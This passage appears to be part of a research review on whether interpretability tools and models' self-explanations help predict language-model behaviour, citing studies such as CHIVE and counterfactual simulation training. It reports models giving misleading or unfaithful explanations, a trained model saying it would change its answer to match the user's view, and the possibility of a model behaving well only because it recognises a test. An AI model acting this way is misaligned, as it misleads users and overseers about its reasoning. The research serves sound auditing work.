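Changing the names to "a" and "b" almost eliminated the error, which is strong evidence that the original names caused it. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference, so that code was not the cause. Asking Gemma about bugs helped, but the error remained common, so it was not just a failure to mention problems unprompted.

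Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the cases in between. The gap is useful because chance alone can cause sizeable differences. If two batches of 30 answers both have a true rate of 50%, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points.

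### Predictions with and without interpretability tools

Karvonen and colleagues then had other language models predict whether the claims were true. Some were given only the prompt and Gemma's answer. Others could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. The scores below are the chance that a predictor ranks a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.50.

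| Predictor | No tool | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The result was similar for a second target model and when the researchers allowed more queries.

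The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, which the predictors could already see in the text, but rarely connected the two. Of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause for only three. Sometimes its descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma filled in the name of a streamer, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. The autoencoder's output suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, but the experiments showed that Gemma had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt.

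Similar tools had done well in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues note that such training often leaves easily noticed traces unrelated to the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. An auditor that finds planted flaws may therefore do worse on natural ones, which is also a reason for caution about the stroke audit.

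The predictors could read Gemma's activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier finding that swapping activations can help predict wrong answers. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues add that Anthropic often uses such tools on more complicated behaviour, where they may work better. Until there is evidence that they do, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

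### Models' explanations of themselves

Mayne and colleagues found that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict how they will answer similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to classify cases such as heart patients and employees who might quit, and to explain each answer. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the answers to other real cases from the same data that differed from the originals in at most two facts. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

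The explanations also misled all five predictors in about 5% to 15% of cases. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve.

In the CHIVE study, explanations from two Qwen models did not help predictors. One likely reason is that CHIVE deliberately looks for surprising behaviour, while Mayne and colleagues used routine classifications, where an explanation can include the facts that mattered. In one CHIVE example, a Qwen model always chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list of shows, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

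People may benefit less than language models do from a model's explanations of its own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. With 700 questions, a two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Two language models improved by about 15 and 30 points on average. However, they could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often.

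The size of the benefit also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. People gained six points when the new question included extra facts, but almost nothing when a language model had written it freely.

The type of explanation can matter too. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three small language models on questions about short passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterwards improved them by only 3 to 4. Their first paper found no clear difference between the two. In the second, the original and altered questions were about the same passage, so reasoning about it could help with both.

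Much of that help did not depend on which model had written the reasoning. Reasoning from Llama-3 improved predictions of Llama-3's own answers by 24 points and of the other two models' answers by about 18. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and the replacements provided about 88% to 95% of the original gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information that another model could supply, and a small part from information the model has about itself.

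### Training models to predict their own answers

Training might make models' explanations more accurate. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered prompts. When the prompts contained hints, such as a professor's opinion, the training raised a combined score by about 35 points. The score measures both catching the hint's influence and avoiding false alarms. The training rewarded reasoning that disclosed this influence but did not reward resisting it, and one trained model wrote openly that it would change its answer to match the user's view.

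The improvement was only about 2 points on more general altered questions, and training on one kind of question did not help with the other. Training also helped little with hints against an answer, such as a note marking it incorrect. A large improvement on planted hints is therefore poor evidence that a model can explain its behaviour in general.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with training on CHIVE's varied experiments. They trained two Qwen models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including prompts from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text. They also improved on planted hints, which were not in the training data. For example, before training, the smaller model nearly always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its answer.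 Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of cases where the answer did change and 9% of cases where it did not.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones, because the effects confidently described in the explanations often did not exist.

The models also showed no sign of having learned to examine their own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations may still be real, since they tested explanations from models without this training. But both studies suggest that an outside model with good evidence can do nearly as well as the model itself.

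A full CHIVE investigation costs about one to two dollars, so a tester who can rerun the model usually does better to treat an explanation as a suggestion and test it by editing the prompt. This is much harder when no edit isolates the suspected cause, for example when a model may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.
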